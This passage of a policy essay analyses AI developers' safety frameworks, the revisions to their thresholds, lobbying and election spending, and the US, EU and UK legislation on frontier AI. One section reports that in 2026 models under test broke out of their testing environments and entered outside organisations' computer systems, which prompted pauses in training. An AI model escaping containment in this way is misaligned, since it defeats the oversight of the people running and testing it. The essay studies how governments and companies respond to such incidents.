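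The next revision could be stricter. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic is considering a change to ensure that people stay in control of developing its frontier models. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

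#### The weapons threshold

Anthropic's change to its threshold for new weapons is better evidence of the danger in letting a company revise its own rules. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the changes since the previous report. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that since May 2026 a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts to meet it. In August Anthropic said its models might give such attackers significant uplift, meaning help beyond what they could get elsewhere, but did not meet the new threshold.

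A model that provides significant uplift sounds much like one that can significantly help, so Anthropic's models might have crossed the old threshold if it had still been in force. The company said it changed the wording to follow the threat it was worried about more closely, and "significantly help" was vague and did need work. The change may also have had little practical effect, since crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to extend existing protections to more kinds of request, not to pause. Even so, an outside body should have approved the change, because the company benefited from it within three months. The Next Web reports that the Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review.

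In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would like them to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count.

One part of the new wording is an improvement. Anthropic compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

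### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework in April 2025. The new version cut the risk levels from four to two, "high" and "critical". OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to the company's ordinary usage rules. The three remaining categories were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, which is also a fixed baseline.

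Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's staff ran the tests and an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations. The company's leadership made the decision, with oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI could consult outside experts, but they could not overrule the company.

OpenAI also added a clause saying it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit when OpenAI can use the clause, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

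Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier. In February 2025 it wrote that some of its safeguards would do society little good unless other developers adopted them too, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. The September 2025 version of its framework added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, while OpenAI shortened its list that year. Google DeepMind also wrote its own thresholds and decided whether its models had reached them.

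By the spring of 2026, all three companies had made at least some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. This is understandable for a company in a race, but if every developer reserves the right to relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for all.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at both companies and at Anthropic and Meta. METR says the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. The report gives outsiders some view of how these developers manage AI agents, but METR took part by invitation and could not order any of them to change a threshold.

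### How outsiders score the frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI, the nonprofit that Campos founded, published a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, scoring them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve considerably just by copying one another.

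Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make it pause development. Campos had criticised the same gaps in 2023, and his organisation chose the criteria, so a low score partly reflects his view of what a framework should contain, though anyone can check whether a framework includes a number. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague document might still behave carefully. The scores predate version 3.0, which removed one of the clearer pause commitments and added more reporting.

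### Thresholds in public rules

Governments have mostly set the thresholds that determine which developers a law covers, and left developers to decide which capabilities are dangerous. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk starting at 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

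These thresholds are attractive mainly because a developer can't lower its operation count by rewriting a policy, but they go out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years, and the new model would fall below California's threshold. In both the EU and California, a public body is responsible for noticing when a threshold is out of date. The European Commission can change the EU figure, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the state's definitions each year.

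California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. But each large developer writes its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk. The law requires the developer to publish them, follow them, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but it can't use the law to reject a threshold for being too high.

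Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and writes in its scaling policy that it does not adopt the definitions in laws such as SB 53. A promise that appears only in the voluntary scaling policy may therefore be easier to abandon than one in the compliance framework.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four risks that every signatory must assess, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But signatories define their own levels of risk and explain which ones they would accept. They must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which gives a regulator the chance to object.

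The American federal government has been less open. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it previewed to large companies but did not disclose to the public. Officials have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since developers could train models on the answers and some questions might help people make weapons. Those reasons apply much less to the level at which officials would consider a model dangerous. If officials keep that level secret, voters can't tell whether the government is stricter than the companies or has adopted their thresholds.

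### Whether anyone else could have written them

Defenders reply that in 2023 only developers had the knowledge to write the first thresholds. This is mostly right, because developers had the models, the computing power and the staff who knew how to get the best performance out of a system, while governments had only begun to hire such people. The many versions of Anthropic's research threshold suggest that a legislature would have chosen a bad definition and found it hard to correct. Anthropic made a similar point in 2024 when it stopped requiring its board to approve tests in advance, saying that the most accurate tests changed too often.

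METR, a nonprofit, did much of the early work on if-then commitments, so outsiders were able to contribute even at that stage. They can do more now. Once METR had Anthropic's figures, it worked out how close the company was to its research threshold, which suggests that lack of access is a bigger obstacle for outsiders than lack of expertise.

Developers could also keep drafting thresholds without having the final say over them. A company might propose a new definition, publish its reasons and wait 60 days for an outside body to approve it, with a faster procedure for changes that make the rule stricter. That would have allowed most of Anthropic's technical corrections while requiring someone with no stake in the result to review the change to the weapons threshold. Anthropic accepts much of this in principle, writing in its current policy that third parties should probably decide which developers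 have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

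## What developers did when binding laws were proposed

Legislators in Europe and the United States have been proposing binding rules for AI since 2021, and developers' letters, lobbying and donations show that they responded in different ways. Anthropic usually asked for a weaker bill and then supported it. OpenAI more often asked for voluntary federal arrangements in place of state law, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed most state rules outright.

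### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first safety framework. Legislators later considered adding duties for general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents *TIME* obtained in 2023. Google and Microsoft also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that put such models to risky uses.

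In November 2023, near the end of negotiations over the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules. The three governments did want company promises to replace law, but those promises were mostly to describe what a model could do, and included no capability thresholds that would trigger safeguards.

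The attempt failed, and the final Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law.

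Delay came later and mostly affected other parts of the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models and restrict the models' sale. Companies and friendly governments tried to substitute promises for law but failed, so Europe's experience gives little support to the effect claim.

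### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have put something close to the companies' own frameworks into law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to set up a safety programme before training such a model and assess its risks before releasing it, with outside auditors checking the assessment. A new state body, the Division of Frontier Models, would have supervised developers, and the state could have sued them before anyone was harmed.

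Anthropic (2024) declined to support this version in a letter of 23 July. It agreed that developers should have to publish a safety plan, but thought the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposal, the state would step in only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the new division and to have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

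Anthropic used its Responsible Scaling Policy to argue both for requiring safety plans by law and for making that law weaker. It cited the policy as proof that such plans were a reasonable burden for any company able to train so large a model. But it also said that applying the policy to a product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities", and that state agencies might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

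Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, amended the bill on 15 August in response to industry advice, removing the division and the penalty for perjury (Bustamante). A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised developers instead, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The company still disliked the state's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

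OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of the same date, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

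In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, ignored whether a model was used in risky settings, and could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not mention the companies' voluntary frameworks. The message is good evidence that the evidence-first position influenced him, or at least gave him respectable reasons for the veto, but it contains no evidence that the frameworks did.

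The letters reveal more about motive. Anthropic told the governor that the bill was probably worth having, which a company that only wanted delay had no need to do. But the version Anthropic preferred mostly required what it was already doing. Its offer to accept more liability was a larger concession, though a company gives up little by accepting liability for a catastrophe it thinks unlikely. OpenAI's opposition fits a desire for delay better, but it also fits a sincere preference for federal law. Its later proposals help to distinguish between these explanations.

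### What the states passed instead

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. It also protects whistleblowers. Its thresholds still depend on computing power, a feature he had criticised in SB 1047. He may have thought a crude threshold more tolerable in a law that mainly requires disclosure, as Casper and colleagues do, but the threshold seems unlikely to have been his decisive objection to SB 1047.

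Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. In August 2025, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. The federal agreements were voluntary, so OpenAI was asking the state to accept a voluntary commitment in place of a legal duty. California accepted only a narrow version, which lets officials recognise equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents.

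New York's RAISE Act shows how a milder law can weaken a stricter one. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the bill was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

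In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill in spring 2026 that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, *WIRED* reported. Anthropic opposed it. The state instead enacted SB 315, which is similar to the California law but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

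Comparing these laws with SB 1047 gives a rough measure of what the veto cost in time and strength.

| Duty | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | From 2025 | California, from January 2026 |
| Outside audits | From 2026 | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from 2027 |
| Liability tied to the quality of the plan | Included | Left out of SB 53 |

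The veto delayed requirements for safety plans by about a year and for audits by about two. Several developers and investors had sought the veto, so the delay supports the view that industry opposition postponed binding law. It is much weaker evidence that if-then commitments did so.

### Overriding the states

In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government, for instance by giving it access to models for testing. In return, federal preemption would give them relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. This is the clearest case of a developer offering voluntary measures in exchange for freedom from binding rules.

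OpenAI's stated reason was that inconsistent state rules would slow American companies and help China. That could be sincere, and one national law might well be better than fifty state laws. But if OpenAI wanted a national law, it could have asked for binding federal duties in the same submission, and it asked for a voluntary partnership instead. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic's submission that month focused on government testing and export controls.

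In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's AI law took effect the following month.

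#### The House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could displace all three state frontier laws.

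Some of the exchange would have replaced binding duties with voluntary ones. California requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the draft would override part of that law and have a federal agency develop voluntary standards instead. The draft would also have ended California's requirement that developers of every size publish summaries of their training data.

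Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Lawyers at LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The three-year limit offers some protection, but Congress gave cigarette companies a temporary shield in 1965 and extended it when it was about to expire.

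The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's duties for developers, which grow with the developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophe is imminent. Federal auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

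The new bill would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. That change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Carson's group remained critical in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, partly because the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would still be stronger than SB 53 in important respects. Whether preemption delays strong regulation depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws, and this bill offers considerably more than the voluntary partnership OpenAI proposed in 2025.

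#### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

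A power to block releases would go well beyond anything in the state laws. It would also answer part of the control claim, because someone outside the company could overrule its judgement that a model was safe.

### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in fees for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though much of that may have concerned matters other than AI.

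These totals don't show which side a company took. Anthropic had supported several of the bills, and Quartz (2026) reports that it spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, compared with OpenAI's $1.2 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety advocacy group, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Election spending is easier to interpret because the two main networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, have stated their aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing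 from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million himself, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a consistent figure of $250 million for the AI and cryptocurrency industries together, $170 million of it from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total at more than $180 million, but it counts donations by AI companies and individuals, including those to groups that don't disclose their donors. Groups may use some of that money to pay staff or keep it in the bank instead of spending it on races.

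The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of election filings puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against the author of a state AI law, which is good evidence that its donors wanted to discourage such laws. The strategy, which Sledge traces to the crypto industry, is to build a large fund and punish candidates who favour regulation. It could work even if the targeted candidate loses to someone with similar views, because other legislators may decide that sponsoring an AI bill isn't worth the risk, though nobody can count the bills deterred this way.

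The general election gave legislators less reason to fear AI money in politics. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

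None of this money depended on if-then commitments. The donors to Leading the Future openly fought state laws, and a company can publish a careful safety framework while its president pays to defeat the people who would make it binding. Spending by executives and investors is better evidence of motive than the text of the frameworks, and it supports the claim that developers want to postpone regulation in the case of OpenAI's president but counts against it in the case of Anthropic.

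### What the laws took from the frameworks

Defenders are right that the frameworks served as a template for legislation. Anthropic pointed out in July 2024 that SB 1047's safety protocols were similar in spirit to its own policy and to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, SB 315 and both House bills all require large developers to have such a document. The EU's code does too, although the EU decided to legislate before the frameworks appeared.

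The American state laws require developers to write a safety framework but leave out most of the "then" in if-then commitments. They don't specify what safeguards a dangerous model needs or when development must stop. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require the company to keep that promise. Europe's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them.

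Anthropic had warned Newsom in August 2024 that under a law that relied on disclosure, companies might "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It considered stronger incentives essential and suggested liability, insurance or private regulators. The fines in SB 53 make breaking a framework more expensive than breaking a voluntary promise, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

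The commitments did serve as a template for legislation, and the resulting laws were modest. This fits both Karnofsky's remark that legislators find it easier to require what developers already do and the critics' worry that companies would end up writing the law. New York is the critics' best example, because its bill originally set a substantive limit on releases but became a disclosure law once California's milder text was available.

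#### The 2024 timetable

In September 2024, Karnofsky suggested that in about two years policymakers might write regulations based on proven commitments. His timing was roughly right, or a little cautious. California's law took effect 16 months after his suggestion, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers after 23 months.

He expected industry standards and outside audits to mature before regulation did, but legislators passed disclosure laws first, and mandatory audits will not begin until 2028. The laws also fell short of what he had imagined. He thought they would be built on commitments that companies had shown to be workable, but the most important commitment, to pause, proved unworkable for the company that had pioneered it. A critic could fairly say that the wait produced only binding paperwork requirements. A defender could answer that these requirements arrived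 on time and that no stronger American law was likely to pass sooner, though SB 1047 is a large exception.

Anthropic made a similar forecast in its August 2024 letter. It thought rules that prescribe particular safeguards might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", or between August 2026 and August 2027, once best practices were better established. Anthropic will have kept to that schedule if it supports a bill with prescriptive safeguards by the later date. If it says in late 2027 that the field is still too young, critics will be able to cite the letter to show that a developer pushed back its own timeline.

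### When the evidence arrived

In the summer of 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents were direct evidence of a danger, not an inference from benchmark scores, so they were a good opportunity to see what companies and governments do once evidence appears.

#### The companies

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of the changes, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

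Campos predicted in 2023 that developers would call a pause unrealistic, but OpenAI, one of the leading developers, paused twice in two months with no law requiring it. This supports the idea that companies will stop when they see a specific danger. But the second pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI chose when it began, what had to change and when it ended. An 11-day pause to fix a containment problem is far easier for a company to accept than the pause of months or years that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might have required. The 11-day pause resembles DuPont's switch to new refrigerants more than a decision to give up a product.

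#### The governments

The European Commission could act under a law it already had. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it opens them then, about five months will have passed since the first disclosures.

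A statement in the July press release on the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. The sponsors had published their draft in June, so the incident can't have prompted the bill, but it gave them a better argument for it. In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By September he was negotiating over a power to block model releases.

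Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. None of these bills had become law by early December.

The evidence therefore changed what legislators were willing to discuss, but not yet what the law requires of American developers. This counts against the usual evidence-first position, because most people who wanted to wait had not said which finding would be enough to justify regulation, so nobody was committed to a response when models broke into real systems. Transformer's warning about a legislature that starts work only after a tripwire is crossed looks sound, although five months is too short to conclude that Congress will do nothing.

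The same events reflect better on conditional rules that are already law. The Commission could ask about this failure without having predicted it, and the threat of fines gives companies a reason to answer. Where a conditional promise had no regulator behind it, each company decided how serious its own incident was. The critics are right that a regulator should hold the power to respond, though the designers of if-then commitments were also right that the response should be decided in advance.

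Even the European law may not cover these incidents. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think its research exemption puts testing before release outside the Commission's authority. The models were being tested when they got out, so the investigations may depend on whether a rule written for products also applies to such testing.

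## Governments that put capacity before binding international rules

The European Commission had a law and an office to enforce it, so it could question OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into other organisations' systems. No international body has such a law or office for AI. Since 2023, governments in talks on AI have mostly agreed to pool scientific advice, set up institutes to test models and open channels for reporting incidents, leaving binding rules for later. Critics suspect that governments friendly to the industry use these preparations to put off binding rules indefinitely.

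Officials can reasonably put capacity first, because a government that can't tell what a model can do will struggle to write a sensible limit or check whether another country is observing it. They start with shared science, then build up testing and reporting, and write binding rules if the evidence supports them. The ozone treaties followed this order, with a research convention in 1985 and limits on CFCs two years later.

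But "if the evidence calls for them" is vague. To turn that last step into an if-then rule, governments have to specify what finding would trigger binding rules, who has the authority to declare that the finding has been made, and what must happen then.

### Thresholds in the Seoul commitments

The promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 come closest to passing this test because they include a trigger and a consequence. According to the UK government, each company would publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. In the most extreme circumstances, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below its threshold.

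The company sets the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", but doesn't need their approval. A developer could hear its government's objections, publish the threshold unchanged and still keep the commitment. The words "as appropriate" also leave room for not asking the government at all.

Governments also have a limited right to information. Under the wording reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies will report publicly on how they carry out their promises, except where they judge that this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should" share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

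The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. By then four more had signed, including the chipmaker Nvidia, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. Outsiders have had to count who complied. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. This count measures only whether a document exists. Anthropic counted as having published one both before and after it dropped its promise to pause. The Seoul summit gave nobody the job of deciding whether dropping the promise broke the commitments, and it may not have, since Anthropic sets its own thresholds.

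At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would include the point at which a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards, for example by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Shared thresholds would have provided an outside standard for judging the companies' promises. But the Paris summit's closing statement contained no thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

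### Britain's long wait for a bill

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and built the first government institute for testing frontier models, so it is the best example of how building capacity before agreeing to binding international rules works when a government takes that approach seriously.

#### From Sunak to the postponed bill

On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, said the answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He also accepted much of the critics' claim about control, saying that only the developers were testing their models, that they had incentives to move fast, and that the country shouldn't rely on them "marking their own homework". Computer Weekly reported that his remedy was to build the government's own ability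 to evaluate models.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He called the idea that nobody understands AI "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how the technology works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. He and Sunak may have had different dangers in mind. In 2023, researchers understood biased hiring tools fairly well but knew much less about whether a future model might help build a weapon.

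The Bletchley summit a week later produced a declaration, an arrangement for vetting models before release and an international panel of experts, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. All three added capacity, but the new institute could test models only if the companies allowed it.

In February 2024 the UK government came closer to saying when it would legislate. Mondaq's *UK government response to AI regulation consultation* summarises the government's view that rules made too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date and stifle innovation. It would introduce binding measures only if it decided that existing measures were no longer adequate. The government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* also made a case for targeted duties on the few organisations building the most capable general-purpose systems.

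This resembles an if-then rule, with ministers as the decision-maker and targeted duties as the consequence. Its trigger is weak because "no longer adequate" is a judgement that was not tied to any specific finding. Computer Weekly reported that the government already thought voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk", yet it still held off.

Labour won the election that July and promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024) reported. According to Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025), nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already agreed to submit models for government testing before release, and the modest bill Labour planned would have required them to do so. A voluntary commitment was about to become law, as its defenders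 had hoped.

Ministers then postponed the bill. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration. One source told *The Guardian* there were no firm proposals yet. Another said ministers had a bill ready before Christmas 2024 but worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A government spokesperson said in City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* that ministers were refining their proposals and would consult the public "in due course". According to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, the next King's Speech left out AI legislation.

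#### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Pressure for a law grew in the months after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its concerns were discrimination, privacy and access to redress, so the bill would not have focused mainly on catastrophic risk. But it also found the law too lenient on developers, because they could pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

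Nine days later, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He did not say what would lead it to adopt or reject any of them. He was blunter at Labour's conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports him saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal.

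John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this overstated English law. Training on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but the usual result is a civil claim by the owner. Narayan's argument also applies only to models built in Britain. A company can train a dangerous model in Texas and offer it to British users without anyone breaking British copyright law.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be nearing a point at which it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes the G20 countries will agree during its presidency in 2027:

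- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These aims are sensible, and the third would somewhat loosen the companies' control over their own assessments, but none yet has a trigger or a consequence. To turn the first into an if-then rule, the G20 might agree on a hypothetical threshold: once AI agents run nine in ten of a developer's training experiments without a person approving them, the developer must tell its government within three days and stop until an independent assessor is satisfied. Negotiators would dispute every part of such a rule, but they would have specific terms to discuss. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards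 before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may include some triggers and consequences.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a domestic bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. The compact's target date is the G20 summit of November 2027, but the bill has no timetable. If ministers wait for the summit, they will start on the bill four years after Sunak's speech.

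In the neighbouring field of cybersecurity, the government is legislating without waiting for other countries. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will make organisations that run essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. These rules have a trigger, a deadline and a penalty, and they didn't need a G20 agreement first. Burnham conceded that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider challenges of AI.

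### Treaties, the United Nations and the two largest powers

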